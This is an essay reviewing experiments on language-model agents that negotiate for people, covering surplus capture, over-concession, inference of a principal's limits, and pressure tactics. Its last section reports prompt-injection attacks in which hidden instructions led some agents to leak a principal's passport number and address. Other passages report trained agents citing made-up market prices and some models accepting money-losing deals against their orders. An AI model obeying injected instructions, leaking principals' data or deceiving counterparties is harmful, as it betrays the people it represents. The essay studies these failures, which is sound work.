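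The typical agent's ranking of the ten books matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may well be, since taste in books is hard to predict even among friends. But given a random pair of those books, an agent would still pick the wrong one almost four times in ten. How much that matters depends on which pairs the agents got wrong. Confusing two books that the reader likes about equally does little harm, but it counts the same in the percentage as confusing a favourite with a book the reader would never open.

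Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. The separate rankings make it possible to distinguish poor trading from poor information. If an agent swaps a thriller for a history of Rome because it believes its principal prefers history, the trade is a success by the agent's estimate. If the principal ranked the thriller higher, the loss comes from the estimate, and better bargaining would only have made the agent more likely to get the wrong book.

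The experimenters then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. The model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This fits the finding about missing information, because instructions about how to trade give the agent no information about its principal's taste.

Taste in books is unusually personal, though, so the 61% figure is a poor guide to how well an agent would understand someone disputing a refund. Nearly everyone in that position wants the money back quickly, and most of what the agent needs is on the receipt. The figure is more relevant to flats, jobs and holidays, where two people with the same budget can want opposite things.

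In Project Deal, the office marketplace of December 2025, Claude interviewed participants for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. One man's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic remarked that a person probably would not have bought the same snowboard twice, but that the agent had by chance formed an uncannily accurate model of his preferences.

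The agent judged the man's taste correctly but did not know what he already owned. Asking him to rank items might not have helped, since he could sincerely have ranked that snowboard first. If the brief did not include this information, the purchase was also faithful in the sense used in the previous section. One question would have prevented the purchase, but the set-up did not allow the agent to ask any.

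### Whether instructions change the result

Some participants in Project Deal also told their agents how to bargain. One wanted colleagues to think of him as nice, while another asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressiveness. Aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a difference chance could easily produce. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and after Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was only about $1. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more per item than other buyers, also well within the range of chance.

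The result for buyers is less conclusive than it seems. The published figures imply a margin of error of about $4 either way, in a market where the median item cost $12. The data are therefore compatible with aggressive buyers saving $3 an item, more than the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus 4.5 rather than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have differed from the rest in other ways.

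Anthropic doubts that the agents were simply ignoring their instructions, and cites a participant who asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck and got it in full. That is good evidence that the agents followed instructions about style. Holding out for another $5 is a different skill, and an agent could sound tough without doing it. Price is also the wrong test for the man who wanted to seem nice, because he got what he asked for if his agent sold cheaply and his colleagues liked him for it.

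Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a much stronger effect from one kind of instruction. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini), Google (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B). A seller that makes a product for $30 a unit bargains with a buyer that resells it for $60, and they must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the seller doesn't. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree.

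In the main experiment, each agent's prompt also gave both sides' discount factors, which represent how patient they are. Profit is multiplied by this factor for every round that passes, so a profit of $100 agreed in the third round counts as $81 with a factor of 0.9, but only $16 with a factor of 0.4.

In theory, patience is worth a great deal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how two fully informed parties would divide a fixed sum if they took turns making offers. The party that opens receives a share of

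(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. A buyer with a factor of 0.9 who opens against a seller with 0.4 gets 0.6/0.64, or about 94%. If they exchange factors, the buyer gets 0.1/0.64, or about 16%. The impatient side gives way because refusing an offer costs it more than a better offer would bring.

Differences in patience shifted the agents' deals in the direction that theory predicts, but by much less. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 71% of the surplus on average, and impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40%. Liang and Xu calculated that with ideal players, the buyers' shares would have been about 91% and 13%, allowing for the buyer's private information. All nine models tended towards an even split.

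Liang and Xu's headline figure is that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. But the four factors they considered (patience, who made the first offer, the level of demand and the model's capability tier) together explained 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience alone explained 13.8%, far more than the other three, but about 85% of the variation had other sources.

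One of these was evidently which company made the model. With much the same prompts, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus when both agents ran on OpenAI's models, 50% on Google's and 70% on Alibaba's. The extreme case was Qwen3-Max, where the buyer got 91%. A principal who moves a tested brief from one vendor's model to another's may therefore get quite different results.

### How both findings can hold

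The results of Project Deal and of Liang and Xu are compatible because the two studies gave agents different kinds of instructions. A discount factor changes what every offer is worth. An agent with a factor of 0.4 loses 60% of its potential profit for each round it delays, while an agent with 0.9 loses 10%, so the two have good reason to behave differently. An instruction to negotiate hard doesn't specify what a deal is worth or when to walk away, and a capable model was presumably already trying to get a good price without it.

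What the counterparty knows also matters. In Liang and Xu's experiment, each agent knew whether the other was in a hurry and could hold out if it was. In Project Deal, a person's request for toughness went into their own agent's prompt, and the other side had no particular reason to give way. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when one side's patience is secret, as it usually is in real bargaining.

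One test left the discount factor out of the prompt, which is closer to how companies set up commercial negotiating agents. Negotiations between equally patient agents lengthened from an average of 3.4 rounds to 4.0, but efficiency barely changed and the order of the three vendors stayed the same. The agents' bargaining habits therefore did not depend on the patience instruction, although it could shift them.

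My reading of these experiments would be too strong if it claimed that tone never matters.

Neither experiment compared giving the agent a number with giving it a tone in the same market. But the evidence suggests that a principal should spend time on facts and figures, such as the cost of a day's delay, before describing the tone the agent should take.

The true discount factor is not always the most profitable one to put in an agent's prompt. Agents can exchange ten offers in seconds, so how much a principal loses by waiting need not match how patiently its agent bargains in each round. Liang and Xu set the principal's true factor at 0.9, kept the counterparty's at 0.9, and tested prompts that stated 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The true figure gave the best average result with all nine models for sellers but with only four for buyers. The other five earned buyers more when the prompt understated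 the principal's patience. Choosing the best of three settings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, and the best setting varied with the model and the true discount factor. Still, a principal may need to know both its true discount factor and how the model responds to the number in the prompt.

Some models also failed to follow an unambiguous instruction. Every agent had orders to refuse a contract that would lose it money. In negotiations between copies of the same model, one side still accepted such a contract in 36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 20% with Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 0.6% across the three mid-tier models and zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. For the stronger models, the larger risk is therefore probably that the principal sets a wrong limit or leaves one out.

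### Different people, different briefs

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and had different principals write the prompts. According to Liang and Xu's summary, differences between principals carried over into the results and were amplified. Imas and colleagues found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how their agents performed, which Anthropic acknowledges is somewhat in tension with its own finding in Project Deal.

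The findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic sorted briefs only by aggressiveness, but prompts that people write freely can also differ in their opening prices, limits, tactics and how much they explain. Any of these could change the outcome even if tone makes no difference. Delegation may therefore preserve some of the inequality between good and bad negotiators, since a person who can't say clearly what they want will give the agent a worse brief.

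People may also ask an agent to behave differently from how they would behave themselves. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) gave participants a choice between their own comfort and a collective benefit to the environment. Participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle to make the choice cooperated more than those who made it as drivers. The researchers attribute this to programming the choice in advance, which makes the immediate selfish reward less salient. They found evidence of the same effect outside driving.

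If the effect carries over to bargaining, a seller who would hold out for $540 in person might write "be fair, $500 is fine" in the agent's instructions the evening before. An agent that asks the seller would then learn more generous preferences than one that learns from the seller's past sales. Neither set of preferences is obviously the true one, but a faithful agent follows the seller's instructions and can mention any conflict it notices.

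## Conceding too much

An agent can know and keep to its principal's limit and still sell for less than it could have got. It over-concedes when it captures less of the surplus than a competent agent could have won from the same counterparty, unless the principal asked it to. Selling the bicycle to the buyer with the $600 limit captures 25% of the surplus at $450 and 85% at $570.

The comparison with a competent agent is necessary because no fixed percentage works as a standard. An agent can't expect 100%, since the buyer hides its limit and would gain nothing from such a deal. An even split doesn't work either, because 40% is a good result against a stubborn buyer and 60% is a poor one against a careless buyer. Experimenters can set both limits themselves and run many agents against the same counterparty, which someone selling a single bicycle can't do.

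An agent that accepts a low price has not conceded too much if the principal wanted the compromise, for example to sell quickly or to keep a neighbour's goodwill. Price-only experiments can treat a low share as a failure because the experimenter has defined the principal as wanting only a better price.

### How fast to come down

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, set out rules for the pace of concession, drawing on their work on agents for British Telecom's process of quoting prices to customers. In the simplest rules the next offer depends only on the time left. For a seller who starts from $700, will go no lower than $400 and has ten rounds, the ask in round *t* is

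700 − 300(*t*/10)^(1/β).

The number β (beta) controls how the ask falls over time. With β = 1 it falls by $30 a round. With β below 1 it hardly moves until the deadline is near, a style researchers call Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. With β above 1 it drops quickly at the start, which is called Conceder. In every case the ask reaches the seller's limit at the deadline. The full rule also has a constant, set to zero here, for how much the agent concedes in its opening offer.

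The agent also needs a rule for accepting bids. The usual rule is to accept a bid at least as good as the offer the agent is about to make, since a seller has no reason to refuse $510 and then ask for $490. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) found this to be the most common rule among the competition and research agents it surveyed.

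Suppose the buyer bids first in each round, offering 300 + 30*t* dollars in round *t* and reaching its full $600 in round 10. The table shows the asks that three agents would have ready, to the nearest dollar.

| Round | Buyer's bid | Ask with β = 5 | Ask with β = 1 | Ask with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $330 | $511 | $670 | $700 |
| 4 | $420 | $450 | $580 | $697 |
| 5 | $450 | $439 (accepts) | $550 | $691 |
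| 6 | $480 | | $520 | $677 |
| 7 | $510 | | $490 (accepts) | $650 |
| 8 | $540 | | | $602 |
| 9 | $570 | | | $523 (accepts) |

The fast conceder sells for $450 in round 5, the steady one for $510 in round 7 and the firm one for $570 in round 9. They get 25%, 55% and 85% of the surplus, respectively. The buyer behaves identically each time, so the differences come entirely from β.

Only the $450 bid falls in the ask-first band. If the seller rejects it, the next two bids are $480 and $510, so asking can lead to a higher price. The other two sales clear the $500 threshold, which allows the agent to accept without asking but doesn't require it to accept. (Otherwise, the firm agent would have had to stop at $510.) Escalation by price therefore catches an agent that concedes very fast, but not one that concedes somewhat too fast.

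### When holding out loses the sale

The firm agent did best only because the buyer stayed. By round 7 the steady agent has secured $110 of surplus, while the firm agent will get either $170 or nothing. If the buyer has a probability *q* of leaving before round 9, holding out is worth $170(1 − *q*) on average, which falls below $110 once *q* passes about 35%. A buyer with several other bicycles to look at could easily be that likely to leave.

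Two firm agents can also lose a deal that both principals want. If the buyer delays its concessions in the same way, bidding 300 + 300(*t*/10)^5, it offers $477 in round 9 while the seller asks for $523. They would reach a deal only in round 10. If either agent has to stop a round early, there is no sale, despite $200 of surplus.

Faratin and colleagues tested this trade-off by running nine groups of tactics against one another over a single price, in 200 random environments. They expected the firmest tactics to earn most when there was plenty of time. Those tactics got good prices when they closed, but they closed far fewer deals, and roughly linear concession did best on average under both long and short deadlines. With short deadlines, even the fast conceders beat the firm agents. Opening high earned more unless the deadline was short. The researchers acknowledged that the ranking depended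 on the mix of opponents, so β = 1 is a sensible default but may not always be best.

An agent can also stay firm in its offers but become more flexible about accepting. Baarslag and colleagues designed a rule for the final phase before the deadline. The agent looks back over a period as long as the time remaining and accepts the current bid if it is at least as good as the best bid in that period. If the final phase began in round 8, the firm bicycle agent would accept $540 and give up the chance of $570. Baarslag and colleagues' combined rules did better than most of the simple ones.

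An agent can sometimes calculate exactly whether to settle or wait. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting optimally in automated negotiation with incomplete information*, treat this choice as an optimal stopping problem, and give the extreme example of a counterparty that bids at random. Suppose a buyer's bids are equally likely to land anywhere from $400 to $600, and two more will follow the current one. The last bid will average $500, so the agent should accept the one before it only if it exceeds $500. That happens half the time, and those bids average $550. The other half of the time, the agent waits for the last bid and gets $500 on average. Waiting is therefore worth $525 on average, and the agent should accept the current bid if it is higher than that. Real buyers don't bid at random, so the agent has to estimate their next bids from an opponent model, which is much harder.

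### Deals that close and win almost nothing

A language model has none of these rules built in and generates each offer anew. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, measures how much of the available value language-model agents get for their users in two kinds of task.

In the calendar task, an assistant manages its user's calendar for one day and receives a meeting request from another agent. The assistant has a score between 0 and 1 for how much the user likes each time slot, and the other agent's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, and the opening request always clashes with something on the user's calendar. In the marketplace task, a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over one product. Each side has a private price limit, a deal is always possible, and the seller always opens above the buyer's limit. In both tasks,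 the counterparty proposes first and there are at most ten rounds.

Microsoft scores each deal on outcome optimality, the share of the available value that the agent captured, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because an agent can get a good deal by luck, a second measure, due diligence, compares each of its actions with what a fixed "reasonable agent" policy would have done at that point, such as checking the calendar before replying, opening with a favourable proposal, or conceding only after trying better options. The due diligence score is the proportion of actions that match.

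The models were GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning always played the counterparty. All four models completed nearly every task, but in the marketplace they all captured almost none of the surplus, so the typical buyer paid close to its limit. They did better on the calendar tasks but still averaged below the midpoint.

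The diligence scores distinguish two kinds of failure. GPT-4.1 did badly on both measures in 95% of marketplace tasks, neither gathering information nor advocating for its user. The other three models negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of theirs and still got poor prices. If an agent mostly acts as a reasonable buyer would and still gains nothing, either the diligence score misses something important, such as the size of each concession, or this seller was very hard to move. Microsoft's post gives no price result for the reference policy, so it is unclear how much a competent buyer could have won.

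Microsoft also tried a defensive prompt, which told agents to consult every available source and advocate for the best possible outcome. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, which is worth $24 on the bicycle's $200 surplus. GPT-4.1 barely changed in either task. A principal can expect some benefit from such instructions, but the seller still got most of the surplus.

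### Taking the first proposal

An agent can also concede by not looking further for a better offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistants acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The assistants mostly chose among businesses and haggled little. They ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with small open models.

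Every model strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. In some settings, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal in every run.

This habit does no harm if all the proposals are equally good, and waiting for three quotes on a plate of tacos may not be worth it. But another experiment in the same market suggests that it can hurt customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses, received some poor proposals early and accepted them, though they didn't test that explanation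 separately. A seller's agent would make the equivalent mistake by accepting $510 from the first buyer when a second was about to offer $560.

### Knowing what the buyer wants and giving it away

An accommodating agent can waste information about the counterparty that ought to help it. If it learns that the buyer needs the bicycle by Friday, it agrees to Friday delivery without asking for another $30 in exchange.

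*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found agents doing much the same in simulated car sales. Buyer and seller bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery, model, warranty and interior. Both ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. In some conditions, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials. Each side's score ran from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal deal.

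When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. Given the reported errors, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that having the list gave the seller a sizeable gain. The buyer's gain is too large to attribute to chance.

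The agents had understood the list, and in their written reasoning they often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But when they moved towards what the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer, and the better-informed side tended to get the least in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got essentially the same price as those who didn't.

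Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down, before every offer, what it would give up and what it wanted in return. The individual offers looked more like trades, but the deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. One agent would propose a sensible exchange, and the other would answer with a different one that didn't fit with it. Bargaining well seems to require planning over several rounds, which writing down the terms of each offer doesn't provide.

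### Whether helpfulness is to blame

A popular explanation is that developers train these models to be agreeable. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that helpfulness training takes place mostly in cooperative conversations, where openness and a readiness to agree are good qualities. They add that when models negotiate with someone who has opposing interests, the same habits lead the models to disclose information early and concede quickly.

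Their training method, SocialRL, rewards an agent only for how much the final deal is worth to its principal. They applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, training a separate version for each of six negotiation tasks. Two were adapted from Microsoft's benchmark, and a third, Craigslist, involved haggling over second-hand goods. For the two price-haggling tasks, they first trained the model to imitate example negotiations, because training with rewards alone had failed on Craigslist. Scores range from 0 to 1.

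| Task | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.985 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| Average of all six | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.708 |

The trained buyers opened lower and conceded more slowly. In the marketplace, the average opening offer fell from 96% of the buyer's limit to 36%. In one Craigslist case, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150, then $165, refused $250 and bought at $190. Training also nearly eliminated the failure discussed in the next section, announcing the limit in the opening message.

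The calendar agent's firmness led to fewer bookings. It booked meetings in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a model trained only on the marketplace, which stood in for an untrained agent. But it got the user's best slot in 38% of cases instead of 16%. A user who above all needs the meeting to happen may prefer the untrained agent. Some Craigslist agents also learned to cite made-up market prices. Winning a better price that way isn't faithful representation by the standard of candour set out earlier, and a reward based only on the deal's value does nothing to discourage it.

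SocialRL shows that training can greatly reduce over-concession, even in a small model. It is weaker evidence that helpfulness training causes over-concession, because Hua and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after that training. GPT-5.5, also a general assistant, captured almost all the surplus in the marketplace.

Agreeableness also doesn't explain which side concedes. Two equally accommodating agents should meet near the middle, as Liang and Xu's agents tended to. But in Microsoft's marketplace, Gemini 3 Flash did badly as a buyer against a seller using the same model. In the car sales, Qwen3-235B made concessions as a seller and withheld them as a buyer. Perhaps these models have learned that salespeople please customers, but that habit is tied to a role rather than general agreeableness, and it wouldn't explain the weak buyers in Microsoft's test.

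Some of the problem looks like missing skill. Hua and colleagues measured how well various trained versions of the small model inferred the counterparty's preferences and how well they predicted its next move. Only predicting the next move was clearly related to better deals, which fits the car sellers who knew what buyers wanted and gained nothing from it. Instructing the untrained model to reason through both steps lowered its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Helpfulness training probably contributes to over-concession, but an agent can refuse a bad price without being rude. In a task about dividing camping supplies, the trained agents' polite messages rose from 16% to 59% while their firm language rose from 1% to 11%.

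### Whether the opening price decides the result

Microsoft's marketplace result is open to serious doubt because the seller always speaks first and always names a price above the buyer's limit. People who haggle tend to adjust from the first number they hear, an effect known as anchoring, and language models may do the same. A buyer's agent that starts from that price and bargains it down only as far as it must will finish just inside the limit. The near-zero scores might therefore reflect this particular opening more than a general tendency to concede.

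The car sales support this objection. The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. The objection also limits how far Microsoft's figure applies, because many real purchases start at a lower price. A buyer with a $600 limit who pays the full $520 listed for the bicycle still captures 40% of the surplus. Microsoft's test contains no such cases, and its post reports no comparison in which the buyer opens or the seller starts lower.

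But a high opening ask doesn't have to lead to a bad deal. In the worked example, the seller's asks started well above the buyer's limit in two of the three versions, and the buyer still paid only $510 or $570 because its bids followed its own schedule. The trained SocialRL buyers similarly answered an unfavourable price with a very low offer. Being easily anchored is one way an agent can concede too much, and any seller can exploit it by asking for more.

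A larger reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 scored close to zero in Microsoft's post but 0.804 in the version of the marketplace that Hua and colleagues adapted. Both teams work at Microsoft, and both measured the buyer's share of the surplus. Hua and colleagues' paper doesn't explain the gap. Different opponents, instructions or tools could be responsible, in which case the near-zero result reflects a particular set-up as much as the models. GPT-5.5's score of 0.985 also suggests that stronger models can haggle over a single price very well, at least against those sellers. GPT-5.5 has more room to improve on the calendar task, where it scored 0.702.

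## Leaking information and yielding to pressure

Most of the agents in the previous section lost money without much effort from the other side. A counterparty that tries harder can learn an agent's limit and offer no more than that, or it can persuade or trick the agent into doing something its principal never authorised. These tactics often go together, since the easiest way to learn a limit may be to get the agent to state it.

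### Reading the limit from the offers

Every offer an agent makes reveals something, even if the agent never mentions its limit. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) reviews methods developed since about 1997 for building a model of an opponent from its offers. Such a model can benefit both sides by helping an agent find deals that suit the other party, but it can also help a buyer work out how low the seller will go.

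When a deal covers several issues, a buyer's agent can infer the seller's preferences from the offers it receives. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent has made six offers, each with a price, a pickup day and a form of payment. All six asked for cash, four asked for pickup tomorrow, and the price was different every time. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a technique in which the buyer's agent counts how often each value appears and assumes that the seller likes the most common value for each issue best. If the agent also assumes that the seller gives way first on whatever matters least, it can infer that payment matters a lot, because the seller never moved on it. The seller in the earlier example considered a cheque $40 worse than cash, so a buyer who has worked this out can offer cash and ask for almost $40 off.

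Counting works best with many offers. People may exchange only ten in a negotiation, whereas older software agents could exchange thousands in under a minute, according to Baarslag and colleagues. Counting also doesn't reveal the lowest price the seller would accept.

The oldest and most popular method for estimating that price comes from Zeng and Sycara. The buyer's agent lists some possible limits, gives each a probability based on past deals, and revises the probabilities after each offer with Bayes' rule:

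P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

H is a possible limit for the seller, and E is the offer the agent has just seen. P(H) is the probability of that limit before the offer, P(E | H) is the probability that a seller with that limit would make that offer, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the offer.

In the opening example, the seller's agent asked $640, then $580, then $540. Suppose the buyer's agent estimates that the seller's limit is $400, $450 or $500. It has data from past sales, in which 60% of sellers with a $400 limit came down to $540 or less by their third ask, compared with 30% of those with a $450 limit and 10% of those with a $500 limit.

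| Possible limit | Probability before | Chance of an ask this low | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 55% |
| $450 | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 36% |
| $500 | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.33, which is P(E), and dividing each product by 0.33 gives the last column. The buyer's average estimate of the limit falls from $450 to about $427.

By lowering its ask $40 to $540, the seller's agent has made a low offer much more attractive to the buyer. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $600 and is about to make a final offer. Before the $540 ask, an offer of $450 had a 70% chance of success and was worth $105 on average, slightly more than the certain $100 from offering $500. After the ask, the $450 offer has a 91% chance of success and is worth $136 on average.

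The calculation depends on the accuracy of the 60%, 30% and 10% figures, and Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that such figures may be hard to determine. A seller's agent that lowers its price quickly for some other reason will mislead the buyer. The number of possibilities to track also grows exponentially with the number of issues.

A buyer who knows what kind of rule the agent follows can fit a curve to the offers instead of working with probabilities. The steady seller in the previous section asked $670 in the first round and would ask $640 in the second. A buyer who knows that the agent comes down by equal steps and reaches its limit in round ten can extend the line to $400 after those two asks. If the path is curved, the buyer needs to see a few more asks. The same methods can estimate the seller's deadline, and a buyer who learns that the seller moves abroad on Saturday can stall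 until Friday.

Rani (2026) gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000 in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking increases suggest a limit close to $3,000. To measure how much such offers reveal, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations by agents with limits between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three standard machine-learning models to guess the limit from the offers, their timing and the outcome. The models got within about $300 of the limit in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

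These agents revealed their limits unusually easily because they followed one formula that reached the limit by the last of three rounds, so in some cases the final offer was the limit. Rani did not test language models, whose offers are less regular. The 83% is good evidence that a fixed concession rule reveals an agent's limit, but it doesn't show how easily someone could infer the limits of agents in late 2026.

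Rani's remedy is to add a random amount to each offer, larger at the start and smaller towards the end. The guessing models' accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%, and one that adapted to the randomness reached only 34%. But the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 90%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. Rani reports that the agreed price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the agent's limit and counts this as a gain, but a buyer with a budget would rather pay less. The attackers in these tests only watched, and a buyer that chose its own offers to probe for the limit might learn more.

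The problem is worse for a firm than for someone selling one bicycle. If a firm's agent closes a thousand sales a month by the same rule, regular customers have a thousand negotiations to study. Baarslag and colleagues report that agents which never adapt become exploitable once the other side has enough history. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) recommends demanding larger concessions from agents known to concede easily. The firm would see only slightly lower prices in its records.

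### The price of one sentence

Language-model agents also leak more simply, by stating the limit outright. Liu's models did so in about a third of episodes. Because the counterparty in that benchmark follows fixed rules, Liu could replay the same negotiation with one extra sentence and measure how much it worsened the agent's outcome.

Liu measures the normalised surplus, which is 0 for a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 for the best deal a faithful agent could have reached. If the best reachable price for the bicycle were $570, a score of 0.70 would mean a sale at $519 and a score of 0 would mean a sale at $400. The rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When it used the same strategy but added one sentence stating its limit, it averaged 0.00, because every deal it made was exactly at the limit. It also reached a deal in 60% of scenarios, down from 82%.

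Liu then tried this on two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, by adding the sentence to the counterparty's copy of the agent's first message. When the runs with and without the sentence both ended in a deal and the agent had not already revealed the limit itself, the sentence lowered the agent's result by 0.30 and 0.32. Across all scenarios where an acceptable deal was possible, the losses were only 0.21 and 0.12, because the models had revealed the limit unprompted in up to 42% of the original runs. The models also had less to lose than the rule-based agent, since they averaged only 0.19 and 0.10 without the added sentence.

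An agent can leak its limit while trying to be tough. In one episode, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best of the 17 models, was negotiating a credit from an internet provider that had offered $140. The agent asked for $165 and warned that its client would file a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, which was the agent's limit. The deal closed at $145.

### Whether a real counterparty would use it

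Liu's counterparty always takes full advantage of a limit it has learned. Liu acknowledges that current language models are much worse at this, citing experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026).

Pairs of agents haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they reached a deal once the buyer's price was at least the seller's. Sometimes both sides knew each other's limit, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each playing against itself in 80 negotiations per condition.

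Agents that alone knew both sides' limits got less than half of the surplus, although in theory they should have taken most of it. Informed sellers got between 28% and 42%, and informed buyers got between 32% and 37%. When both sides knew everything, they split the surplus roughly evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side drifted towards it. The informed agents tried to mislead the other side, but it didn't help them. A model acting as judge scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying.

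This is a serious objection to treating 0.70 as the usual loss from a disclosure. Against an ordinary language model, an agent that reveals its limit may often lose much less. But in these experiments, the experimenters told the other side the uninformed agents' limits. The agents had not announced anything themselves, so they could still open high and hold out. An agent that has just written "my client needs at least $400" will find it harder to insist on $540.

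The protection is also easy to remove. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding only its own profit. After this training, a buyer that knew the seller's limit lowered the price by a further 45% of the surplus against an untrained seller. Trained sellers that knew the buyer's limit raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above what the buyer could rationally pay. Training also made the agents less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although nobody had rewarded lying.

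A company can exploit a disclosed limit without training a model. It can use a language model to read messages and ordinary software to set prices, with a rule that offers exactly the stated limit. A hospital's billing department or a large retailer that handles thousands of similar disputes has good reason to build such a system. A principal should therefore treat Liu's figure as what a disclosure can cost, not what it usually costs today.

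### Which kinds of pressure work

Besides learning the limit, a counterparty can try to change what the agent does. Liu compared six such tactics with a cooperative counterparty in the same situations. Four changed only the wording of the counterparty's messages: a request for secrets under some pretext, a false deadline, an invented rule capping the price, and a prompt injection, an instruction to the agent hidden in a message and made to look as if it came from somebody with authority. The other two also changed the offers. A lowballing counterparty opened with a distant offer and conceded slowly, and a stonewalling one claimed that its offer was final. The table shows averages over the 17 models, with the change in breaches in percentage points.

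| Tactic | Faithful success | Change in episodes with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 38% | |
| Hidden instruction | 25% | +16 |
| Stonewalling | 29% | +3 |
| Lowballing | 30% | +6 |
| Request for secrets | 35% | +4 |
| False deadline | 37% | +1 |
| Invented rule | 38% | 0 |

Hidden instructions did the most harm and lowered faithful success in every model. Agents obeyed them in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. One agent handed over its principal's passport number and home address to satisfy a fake compliance check. False deadlines, a common tactic in human sales, made almost no difference.

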